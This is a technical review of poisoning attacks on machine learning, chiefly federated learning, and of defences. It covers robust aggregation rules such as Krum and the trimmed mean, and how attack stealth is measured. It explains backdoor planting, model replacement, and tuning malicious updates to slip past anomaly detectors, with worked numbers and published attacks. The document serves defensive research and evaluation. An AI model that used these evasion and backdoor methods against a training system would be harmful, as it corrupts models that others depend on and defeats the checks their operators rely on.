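# Stealth of poisoning attacks against gradient masking and anomaly-based defences in machine learning

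## How poisoning acts through gradients, and what a defender can inspect

A poisoning attack tampers with the training of a machine learning model so that the finished model fails or misbehaves. The attacker may plant bad examples in the training data or, where many parties train one model together, submit false training results. Both methods affect the model through the gradient, a list of numbers that training computes from examples and uses to adjust the model. Many defences therefore flag unusual gradients, or alter gradients by shrinking them, adding noise or blanking out parts. An attack is stealthy when such a defence is unlikely to flag it at a threshold that spares most honest contributions.

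### The gradient step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function L measures how far the model's outputs on some examples lie from the right answers. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

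θ(t+1) = θ(t) − β ∇L(S(t); θ(t))

Here S(t) is the batch of examples for step t, and the learning rate β scales the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and practical optimisers add refinements to it.

Suppose a model with a single parameter predicts y as θx, and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (θx − y)x. Let θ = 1, let the step size β = 0.1, and let the batch hold one example, x = 1 with the correct answer y = 2. The gradient is −1, and the step moves θ to 1.1, closer to the ideal value of 2. If an attacker changes the answer to 0, the gradient becomes +1 and the step moves θ to 0.9. Both gradients are computed correctly from the data and both have size 1, so a defender who looks only at the size of the gradient finds nothing odd.

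How much harm one step does depends mostly on direction. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, use an approximation that holds for small β:

L(V; θ(t+1)) ≈ L(V; θ(t)) − β ∇L(V; θ(t)) · g

V is a held-out set of examples that the defender keeps out of training to test the model, and g is the gradient used in the step. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. When they point in roughly the same direction, the product is positive and the held-out loss falls. An attacker wants the product to be negative but, if that would be too conspicuous, can settle for making it smaller than it should be over many rounds.

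How the attacker can use this depends on how the model trains. With a fixed dataset, as Pang and colleagues describe it, the attacker must plant the examples before training begins and cannot intervene again, and the algorithm feeds them in at random. In online learning, the model keeps training on new data, such as feedback from a recommendation service's users, so the attacker can study the current model and tailor the next batch to it. The overall percentage of poisoned data can also understate the attacker's influence on recent training. For example, an attacker who controls every example for two passes, after 40 clean passes, has supplied only 2/42 of what the model trained on, about 4.76%, but has controlled all of its recent training.

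Federated learning spreads the work over many machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it as a way to learn from the data on people's phones without collecting that data. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and returns only the update. In the simplest version the update is the client's gradient g(k), and the server weights it by the client's share of the examples, n(k)/n:

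θ(t+1) = θ(t) − β Σ (n(k)/n) g(k)

In federated averaging, each client runs many local steps and returns its changed parameters, which the server averages. In every version, the server must largely trust what clients send. A person can spot a mislabelled photograph but can't interpret a vector with a million entries by looking at it.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, and honest software computes the gradients from them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort these attacks by whether they alter only the labels, only the inputs, or both. In update poisoning, which much of the literature calls model poisoning, the attacker controls a client and can send any vector as its update. In the one-parameter model, if valid answers run from 0 to 2, no choice of answer for x = 1 gives a gradient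 above +1. An attacker who controls a client can send +50 instead, which moves θ from 1 to −4 in one step.

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, because poisoned data lead a client to send an altered update. A defence that stopped every malicious update would therefore stop data poisoning too. The survey conjectures that update poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but reports no formal result either way. It also notes that far more clients may be able to poison their data than to change the updates their software sends.

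An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. An attacker who controls only the training data can do this by flipping labels. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the attacker can replace each label l with 9 − l, so that every image of a 3 is labelled 6. If the attacker controls the update, a simpler method is to compute the honest gradient and send it with the sign reversed.

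A backdoor adds a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen or marked, without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model classifies cars as usual unless a green car carries the mark. Some backdoors need no mark, in which case the model would classify every green car as a bird.

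A client that can send any update it chooses can install a backdoor faster. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model w\*, subtracts the current model, and scales up the difference to offset the server's averaging. With 30 clients of equal weight and a server that applies the average in full, the scaling factor is 30. If the model has nearly converged, the honest updates are small, and the server ends the round with a model very close to w\*.

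These attacks require different amounts of knowledge. Flipping labels requires only the attacker's own examples, and reversing a gradient's sign requires only the attacker's own gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, describe more elaborate attacks that first gather the honest clients' updates, and some that also require the server's formula for combining them. Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Someone who plants pages for a web crawler may never see the parameters, whereas a federated client receives them. The backdoor attacker in Sun and colleagues' set-up also holds ordinary training samples from the true distribution, which they concede may be hard to obtain in practice.

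Theorists usually assume the worst case and speak of Byzantine clients, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that such clients know the server's formula and every honest client's vector, and can plan together. A defence that holds under these assumptions also holds against weaker attackers, but an attack that succeeds only under them may be out of reach for a real intruder.

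### What the server can see

The length of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the easiest property to check. In the handwriting experiment of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, and an update multiplied by 30 will usually stand out against that. The server can also measure the angle between an update and the average, or between pairs of updates. Direction is harder to disguise without weakening the attack, since the harm lies largely in the direction. In one form of model replacement that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker tries to evade such checks by training the backdoored model with an added penalty on the kind of distance an anomaly detector might use.

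An update's distance from other updates depends on both its length and its direction. Detectors often turn this distance into an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the update looks, and the server compares that score with a threshold.

A client's updates over many rounds reveal more than its update in any single round. A server that tracks who sent what can average each client's updates over time, which shrinks the random noise in honest gradients but not a small push that always points the same way. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) builds its defence on this and proves that rules which ignore history have a lasting weakness. But the server can only build up a history if clients take part repeatedly. Sun and colleagues put a realistic mobile deployment at 10 million devices or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round.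 Even with 1,000 per round, a given phone would take part about once in 10,000 rounds. The defence suits a consortium of a few hospitals or banks far better, because every member takes part in every round.

The server can also monitor accuracy on held-out data without examining any updates. Pang and colleagues suggest that large services may rely on this kind of check to save computation. It catches an untargeted attack once the damage shows, but it is close to useless against a backdoor, which is designed to leave that accuracy unchanged.

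A company that trains on its own machines can also inspect the examples and the gradient of each one. A federated server can't, and sometimes it can't even see the individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, reveals only the sum of the updates. The server then can't check the length, direction, distance or history of any single update, unless each client can prove in encrypted form that its update stays within bounds. In 2019, Sun and colleagues still considered efficient proofs of this kind a research problem.

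The biggest obstacle to detection, though, is that honest clients' updates also differ from one another. McMahan and colleagues call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples amount to a random draw from the whole. Each client's loss then equals the overall loss on average. Data on real phones is non-IID. One person writes in slang, another photographs only dogs, and a client's own loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Honest updates therefore lie far apart, and *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, gives this as a main reason why malicious updates are hard to detect.

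### Five ways to combine updates, with numbers

The server combines the clients' updates using a formula called an aggregation rule. A robust rule is designed to limit the effect of malicious updates. Here, n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious updates the server is meant to withstand.

Blanchard and colleagues show that a single attacker can control the result when a server takes the mean of n updates. An attacker who knows the other updates can make the mean equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the others.

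The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines and analyses both.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the updates unchanged. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. The score leaves out more distant updates because otherwise one attacker could send an enormous update to move the group's centre, and an accomplice could get picked by sending an update at the new centre.

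Norm clipping scales any update longer than a bound M down to length M and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The server then combines all the updates as before, in this case by taking their mean.

Suppose five equally weighted clients send two-dimensional gradients. Four are honest: A sends (1, 4), B sends (3, 3), C sends (4, 3) and D sends (2, 2). Their mean is (2.5, 3), which we can treat as the true gradient. The fifth client, E, tries to make the mean of all five (−2, −3), roughly the opposite of the honest mean. Using the method above, it sends 5 × (−2, −3) − (10, 12) = (−20, −27). The right-hand column of the table shows the results if E sends the smaller gradient (1, 1) instead.

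| Rule | E sends (−20, −27) | E sends (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−2, −3) | (2.2, 2.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | (2, 2.67) | (2, 2.67) |
| Krum, f = 1 | (3, 3), B's update | (3, 3), B's update |
| Norm clipping at 5, then mean | (1.4, 1.6) | (2.2, 2.6) |

With n = 5 and f = 1, each Krum score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours. B lies at squared distance 1 from C and 2 from D, so its score is 3. C scores 6, D scores 7, A scores 10, and E, at (−20, −27), scores 2,727.

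With every robust rule in the table, the model still moves the right way despite the crude attack. Under clipping, however, the dot product with the honest mean, which governs how fast the loss falls, drops from 15.25 to about 8.3. E has therefore destroyed nearly half of the round's progress while staying within the length limit.

The right-hand column is more troubling for a defender. The median and the trimmed mean return exactly the same vectors whether E sends (−20, −27) or (1, 1), because these rules use only the rank of values near the ends. The attacker therefore loses nothing under them by sending the less conspicuous update. (1, 1) is shorter than every honest update, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Its direction is about 5 degrees from that of the honest mean, while honest client A is 26 degrees off. Its Krum score is 10, the same as A's. It lies 2.0 from the average of all five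 updates, against 1.84 for both A and C. A distance threshold that caught E without flagging A or C would have to fall between those two values, and ordinary noise in the next round could push an honest client past it. However, the concealed attack has a fairly small effect, reducing the round's progress by about 13% under the plain mean.

When two of five clients are malicious, the median of their gradients can have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the malicious ones are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which an honest client sent but which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

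Krum's proof of robustness holds only under certain conditions. Blanchard and colleagues require 2f + 2 < n, which five updates with one attacker just satisfy. They also require the true gradient to be longer than the typical distance of an honest update from it, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For n = 5 and f = 1, the factor is about 4.2. The four honest updates above have a spread of about 1.5, so the gradient would need a length of about 6.5, but its length is only 3.9. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this example, even though Krum chose sensibly in it. MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates, often does better in practice, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

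Robust aggregation rules can also fail with no attacker present, because they treat rare but honest examples as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits where half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so the median and Krum kept selecting gradients from the two most common classes, and the model never learned the other eight.

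### What "gradient masking" means

The term "gradient masking" has several unrelated uses, one of them in privacy. An eavesdropper, or the server itself, can sometimes reconstruct a client's private images by searching for inputs whose gradient matches the one the client shared. Kim and Park (2024), in *Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage*, have each client withhold a random share of its gradient values, which the server then leaves out of the average. In their tests, withholding 40% hid the images well. This method protects the client's data rather than the model, so it is not discussed further here.

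In work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, gradient masking means hiding the gradients that an attacker would use. An attacker usually crafts such an input by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the model's gradients are close to zero or do not point in a useful direction, that search stalls, although inputs that fool the model may still exist. These attacks happen after training, and hidden gradients do not show that the training data or the updates were clean.

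For poisoning, the relevant sense of gradient masking is setting chosen coordinates of a gradient or update to zero during training. Kim and Park mention earlier proposals to mask at random, either to defend against Byzantine clients or to save bandwidth. A mask limits which coordinates an update can change, but not by how much. For example, masking the first coordinate turns E's (−20, −27) into (0, −27). Attackers also use masks. In the Neurotoxin attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the malicious client finds the coordinates that honest clients rarely change and restricts its update to those, so later honest training seldom overwrites the backdoor.

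## How stealth is measured

In the five-client example, a distance threshold that caught the attacker's concealed update would have to be set very close to the distances of two honest updates. Every threshold involves a trade-off between catching malicious updates and wrongly flagging honest ones, so a claim of stealth needs both a detection rate, the share of malicious updates that a defence flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of honest updates that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates, and a server can always reach 100% detection by flagging every update.

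Some papers count the malicious updates that the server accepts. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, define the share of malicious clients that the server passes as benign, and pair it with the share of benign clients that it flags. The second rate is needed to interpret the first, because a server that accepts 95% of malicious updates and 99.9% of benign ones still flags malicious clients 50 times as often as benign ones. The measure has no clear meaning for the median or the trimmed mean, which never accept or reject an update as a whole.

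### When attackers are rare

Suppose a server has 100 clients, 2 of them malicious, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average it flags 1.8 malicious clients and 4.9 honest ones, so only about 27% of the flagged clients are malicious. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for 90% of the flagged clients to be malicious.

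Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that detecting network intrusions requires a very low false-alarm rate. He finds that most machine learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. An attack that detectors usually flag may therefore survive in practice, because the operator has learned to ignore the flags.

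The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures detection without requiring a fixed threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random malicious update scores as more unusual than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

However, the AUC gives false-alarm rates too high for any operator to tolerate as much weight as the low rates that matter. The detector above has an AUC of 0.925 if straight lines join its one operating point to the corners of the plot, yet 73% of its flags are wrong. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with artificial data in a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but too few flags are correct for many security uses.

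An AUC near 0.5 can also be misleading. If a fifth of an attacker's updates score above every honest update and the rest score somewhat below average, the AUC can still be 0.5, even though one of those high-scoring updates may be enough to expose the client.

### Many rounds

Detection rates often refer to a single round, but an attack may need many. If the server has a 5% chance of flagging a malicious client in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance that it flags the client at least once in 60 rounds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

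But if the false-alarm rate is also 5%, the same calculation applies to honest clients. About 93 of the 98 honest clients would have at least one flag after 60 rounds, so the flags would not help the server tell malicious clients from honest ones. Repetition helps the defender only if the two rates differ. Suppose the server flags a malicious client in 10% of rounds and an honest one in 5%. After 60 rounds the malicious client has 6 flags on average, but about 8% of honest clients would also have 6 or more by chance. After 600 rounds the averages are 60 and 30, and an honest client would almost never reach 60 by chance.

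The independence assumption is doubtful for both honest clients and attackers. An honest client with unusual data may trigger the detector in nearly every round, and an attacker whose updates always fall inside the accepted range may never trigger it.

### Closeness to honest updates

Another way to argue for stealth is to show that malicious updates are close to benign ones. For example, the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) keeps its updates within the ranges, lengths and angles typical of benign updates. This closeness is evidence of stealth only against defences that use the same distance measure.

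Suppose honest updates to a model with a million parameters vary independently in each coordinate, with a standard deviation of about 1. Each update then lies about 1,000 from the mean, within a few per cent because some clients have noisier data. An attacker who adds 50 to one coordinate raises the distance only to about 1,001, which is within that normal variation, but the coordinate itself is now about 50 standard deviations from its mean, which a check of that coordinate would detect.

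Suppose two attackers each add the same push of 0.1 to every coordinate. Each attacker's distance rises to about 1,005, and no single coordinate looks odd. But a server that compares clients in pairs could catch them, because the dot product of their deviations from the mean is about 10,000. For two honest clients, it typically falls within about 1,000 of zero.

An attacker can also keep to a limit that is too loose to avoid detection. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where organisations hold different facts about the same people, such as medical and financial records. Each organisation sends numerical summaries of its records, called embeddings, to the one that makes the predictions. One published attack kept its poisoned embeddings no larger than the largest clean one, but that value is itself extreme,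 so a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean embeddings easily catches the attack. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth should be defined using what the defender knows.

An attack's stealth depends heavily on the particular defence, as Shaaban and colleagues' attack shows. It moves chosen values in its updates three to four standard deviations from their estimated mean. A normally distributed honest value would fall that far out in the same direction less than once in 700 times. The attackers tune these updates by simulating the server's defence. In one test they assumed the server used MUD-HoG, which tracks each client's gradient history, but it ran Krum. Accuracy on clothing images collapsed when the attack began at round 10, then recovered to roughly 60–70% from about round 30.

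### Accuracy as a sign of stealth

In their main experiments, Shaaban and colleagues infer evasion largely from the loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 92.62% to 9.22% with MUD-HoG in place, so the defence failed to protect the model. But 9% is no better than guessing among ten digits, and anyone who tested the model would notice.

Other work does the opposite and calls an attack stealthy if accuracy hardly changes. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which plants backdoors in a video anomaly detector, compares accuracy on clean inputs during the attack with accuracy in the five rounds before it. It counts an average drop below 5% as stealthy because accuracy already fluctuates by 2–3% when clients' data differ. This threshold is generous to the attacker, since a steady 4% loss would count as stealthy even though an operator could distinguish it from fluctuation by averaging over several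 rounds.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) criticises judging stealth by whether an attack passes existing defences. It proposes measuring a backdoor's stealth by the mean and variance of ordinary accuracy over the last 10% of training rounds. This measure does not depend on one defence, but it misses any disturbance earlier in training, and a backdoor can leave accuracy intact while its updates look highly anomalous. For attacks that build up before they strike, such as accumulative poisoning, accuracy and anomaly scores indicate stealth only if researchers record them before accuracy collapses.

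### Damage against detectability

The one-parameter model of the previous section shows why a stealthier attack usually does less damage. Its gradient is (θx − y)x, so at a given x, a false answer produces a larger gradient the further it lies from the model's prediction. Error-based filters use that same gap to detect poisoned points. The attacker can compensate for smaller errors by adding more points. At the same x, ten points with an error of 1 produce the same total gradient as one point with an error of 10.

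Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) showed in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attack designed only for damage can be easy to detect. They used an existing attack on LASSO, a linear method that selects a few useful features and ignores the rest. For each of three datasets (spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), they mixed two attack points with 40 legitimate ones and ran four outlier detectors. Three of the detectors, including one that simply measured distance to the nearest neighbour, ranked the attack points as the most unusual on every dataset.

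They then added a penalty to the attacker's objective:

W′ = W − φΛ(x)

W is the damage, Λ(x) is the detectability of attack point x, and φ sets the weight of the detectability penalty. In the experiments, Λ was zero within a chosen distance of the nearest legitimate point and infinite beyond it. The attacker therefore looked for a damaging point within that distance. The detectors seldom ranked the new attack points highest.

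A test on artificial data measured how much this concealment weakens an attack. One unconstrained attack point among 50 legitimate ones cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that discarded any point more than 5 units from its nearest neighbour, the strongest attack that got through cut accuracy only to 93.9%, which is nearly three quarters less damage. Tightening the filter to 1 unit raised accuracy by only another 0.2 percentage points, and Frederickson and colleagues warn that a sensitive filter also rejects legitimate data when conditions drift. The attacker's penalty used the same distance as the filter, so these figures apply to an attacker who has guessed the defence correctly.

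### A regression attack with adjustable stealth

Regression models predict a quantity, such as a house price or a loan's interest rate. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adjust how stealthy the attack is. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and can change both the inputs and the target values of the poisoned points. The poison makes up as much as 45% of the training data. They justify this high figure by noting that data often come from many sensors of the same make, which share the same weaknesses, so poisoning more points gently may take little extra effort.

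The attacker solves a problem with two levels:

maximise over P: α L(V; w\*) − (1 − α) R(P)

where w\* minimises L(T ∪ P; w)

P is the set of poisoned points, T the clean training data and V a validation set. At the inner level, the victim trains the model on T and P together, which produces the parameters w\*. At the outer level, the attacker chooses P to increase the model's squared error on V while keeping the detection risk R low. At α = 1 the attacker considers only damage, and lower values of α give more weight to stealth.

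A natural choice for R would be the poisoned points' error under a cleanly trained model. But that would favour points exactly on the clean regression line, where they do nothing to shift it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use a product:

R(P) = L(P; w₊) × L(P; w₋)

Here w₊ and w₋ are the clean model shifted up and down by σ, the typical size of its errors. For a single point at distance r from the clean line, the product is (r² − σ²)²/4. It is zero at r = σ, rises slightly towards the line and climbs steeply beyond σ. Poison is therefore least risky at distance σ from the line, where it sits among many clean points but can still shift the fitted line.

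The two objectives can differ greatly in scale. In an artificial example without correction, R dominated, and the poisoned points jumped from obvious outliers at α = 1 to inconspicuous ones at α = 0.6, with nothing in between. Dividing each objective by a reference value corrects this. For R, the reference is the highest risk across all batches of poison when α = 1. For the damage, it is the model's validation error after the previous batch or, for the first batch, the clean model's error. The points then move inward smoothly as α falls. The reference for damage is a rule of thumb rather than a true maximum, and α is not a probability of detection. Two attacks at α = 0.3 on different datasets may not be equally hard to spot.

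Finding the best possible poison is computationally intractable, so the attack improves its poison gradually. It trains the model for 30 to 100 steps, works backwards through them to find how each poisoned point affected the outcome, moves the points and repeats. The result may not be the best possible poison, so a more capable attacker might do better.

### What the defences achieved

The study used four datasets, on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, each with between 253 and 9,868 training examples. The attacks targeted linear models on all four datasets and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

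The first round of tests covered three defences. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors. SEVER removes points whose gradients stand out along the main direction in which gradients vary. A later comparison added Proda, which fits models to many small random groups of points and keeps the most consistent result, and DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted data.

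Stealth was measured by defence gain, the percentage by which a defence reduces the model's test error compared with no defence. Against attacks designed only to do damage, some defences reduced error when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, but increased it above that level. Against the stealthiest attacks, at α = 0.1, most defences increased the error of linear models. The defences generally performed even worse with neural networks on the loan data. The stealthier attacks also did less damage to undefended models, as expected from the trade-off between stealth and damage.

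A filter can increase the effect of poisoning, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of the data. Honest values are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1, and a quarter of the data is poison placed at 2. The poison moves the average from 0 to 0.5. A filter then discards the quarter of points furthest from 0.5. This removes many honest points below −1, which were holding the average down, but leaves more than half the poison. The average rises to about 0.55, and a second pass raises it to about 0.63.

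Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism. In an artificial example, they gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, but it still began to miss some once poisoning reached about 24%. They suggest that the model had by then shifted so far that clean points had errors as large as those of the poisoned points.

Defence gain combines missed poison with wrongly discarded honest data, so it can't replace detection and false-alarm rates as a measure of stealth. The tests also fixed the share of points rejected at 40% for defences that need it set in advance, whatever the true share of poison. That setting may have caused some of the harm at low levels of poisoning.

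### BayesClean

The study's own defence, BayesClean, needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of how much is poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance:

σ\*² = 1/β + xᵀΣx

The first term is the model's estimate of the noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty in its parameters. Poison that doesn't fit the pattern of the clean data increases the residual error, which raises the noise estimate and widens the band around each prediction. BayesClean accepts points near the predicted mean, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the furthest. The cut-offs were 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations on every dataset, and in the experiments it rejected the flagged points too.

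BayesClean outperformed most other defences when more than roughly 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. It was only competitive with them when there was less poison and the attacks were more aggressive. DUTI also performed well because it had trusted data, except on Boston house prices. BayesClean also worked on neural networks in most cases, although some gains were negative.

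The cut-off at 0.5 is severe. If the band is symmetric and honest errors are normally distributed, only about 38% of honest points fall inside it when there is no poison. A simple model with plenty of data may still work well without the rest, but the filter may remove rare and important cases. The attacks were also not designed against BayesClean. Since poison widens the band, an attacker who knew the rule might use some poisoned points to widen it and hide others inside.

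### What makes a claim of stealth checkable

A paper that calls an attack stealthy should name the defence, its settings and what the attacker knew about it, then give the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate should be measured on updates from honest clients whose data differ as much as they would in the intended use. The detection threshold must be fixed before the test. Arp and colleagues warn that choosing it on test data inflates results, since an operator may be unable to find the same setting on real traffic. They also recommend simple methods as a baseline, which here means checks on an update's length, its distance from other updates and its individual coordinates.

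A test with few legitimate examples cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. With 40 legitimate examples, as in Frederickson and colleagues' ranking test, a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, far above the 0.2% needed in the 100-client example. Too few runs also leave the detection rate uncertain. If an attack escapes detection in all ten independent runs, the true chance of detection per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

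For attacks that last many rounds, readers also need the number of malicious and honest clients, how often each takes part, and the chance of detection over the whole attack. Zhao and colleagues ask for results across random seeds and training epochs rather than from the final model alone, and for AUC scores both with and without knowledge of the true classes. The damage and detection figures must come from the same runs and attack settings. Otherwise a paper could report damage measured at α = 1 alongside stealth measured at α = 0.1, even though no tested attack had both.

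## Experiments on malicious updates that resemble honest ones

Honest updates differ from one another, so a server has to tolerate some difference, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. In the five-client example, honest clients A and C are about 3.2 apart, so if a server accepts both, a distance of 3.2 from C is not enough reason to reject a malicious update. Several studies have measured how much damage an attacker can do within this tolerance, mostly on small image datasets.

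### A Little Is Enough

Early attacks sent updates far from the honest ones, which is what robust rules look for. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, instead made a small change to every coordinate. Their malicious clients first compute honest updates from their own data. From these they estimate the mean μ(j) and standard deviation σ(j) of each coordinate j across all clients. Then every malicious client sends the same vector:

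μ(j) + zσ(j) for each coordinate j

The attacker needs no access to the honest clients, as long as the malicious clients' own data are representative of all clients' data. The attacker also doesn't need to know the server's aggregation rule, because the same malicious update works against several rules.

The remaining choice is z. The median and the trimmed mean depend on the middle of the sorted values, so Baruch and colleagues look for the largest shift at which the malicious value would itself be the median. For that, the f malicious clients need s honest clients who happen to lie even further out:

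s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

z = the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and Φ(z) is the share of normally distributed values below μ + zσ. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious, so s = 2, the share is 0.96 and z is 1.75. With 12 malicious clients out of 50, s = 26 − 12 = 14, the share is 36/50 = 0.72 and z is about 0.58.

This formula, from the first version of the paper, allows a somewhat too large shift because it treats all 50 values as honest, when only 38 are. At z = 0.58, about 28% of the honest values, or 10.6 on average, lie further out, but the attacker needs 14. To meet that requirement, the attacker would have to reduce z to about 0.34.

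The experiments on lowering accuracy used larger shifts than either figure. They had 51 clients, 20–24% of them malicious, and used a z of 1.5 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They therefore tested attacks that exceeded the limit the formula sets for that share of malicious clients.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for 20% malicious clients. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, then averages, in each coordinate, the n − 4f values nearest to the median. The trimmed mean in these tests averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median. The second column is calculated for 10 malicious clients out of 51, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and that every malicious update passes Bulyan's first stage.

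| Rule | Calculated shift in the result | Reported loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2σ | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | about 20% |

The losses must be relative, since the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A separate test supports this reading, as accuracy fell to 20.9% when every client shifted its values by one standard deviation. That is close to the accuracy with Krum, which returns a single update and was evidently choosing a malicious one.

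The plain mean did best because it diluted the malicious values with all the honest ones. The robust rules discarded honest values on the far side of the median and kept malicious ones near it. Krum did worst because it scores updates by their distance to other updates. An honest update differs from the mean by random scatter in every coordinate, and two honest updates differ by the scatter of both. A malicious update has a deliberate shift in place of scatter, so at z = 1 it is on average as close to an honest update as two honest updates are to each other. The other malicious clients send identical vectors, at distance zero, which gives the malicious update a better score than an honest one. Even with 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

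Baruch and colleagues say that all existing defences fail to detect the attack, but they infer this from the loss of accuracy. A server that compared updates in pairs would find that ten are identical. The attackers could add noise to each copy, but all of them would still share the same shift.

The backdoor experiments are better evidence of stealth because they used z = 0.2, within even the stricter limit. The attacker trained the model on backdoor examples with a penalty that grew quickly once a parameter left the allowed range, then clipped any parameter still outside it. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image, and 12 of 51 clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under the plain mean. Ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under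 the robust rules. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked almost every time under those rules and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Choosing a direction first

The accuracy attack in *A Little Is Enough* pushes every parameter the same way, whether or not that raises the loss. Other attackers first choose a harmful direction, then look for the largest step the server will accept in that direction.

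*Fall of Empires* (2019) introduced inner-product manipulation, in which malicious clients send the honest mean multiplied by −ε. They aim to make the dot product between the honest mean and the server's result negative. If f of the n clients are malicious and the server takes a plain mean, the result is the honest mean multiplied by (n − f − fε)/n. With 12 of 50 clients malicious, that factor is negative only when ε exceeds about 3.2, which makes the malicious updates conspicuously long.

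Krum is vulnerable to much smaller values of ε. Suppose the model has many parameters and the typical distance of honest updates from their mean equals the mean's length. The 12 identical malicious updates then get the best Krum scores whenever ε is below about 0.37. The server takes a step in exactly the wrong direction, using a vector shorter than most honest updates.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang and colleagues (2020) adapt the size of the attacker's step to the server's aggregation rule. For each parameter, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower it, and pushes it the other way. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large step and halves it until a simulation of Krum selects the malicious update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest value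 on the harmful side, since going further would gain nothing, as in the five-client example.

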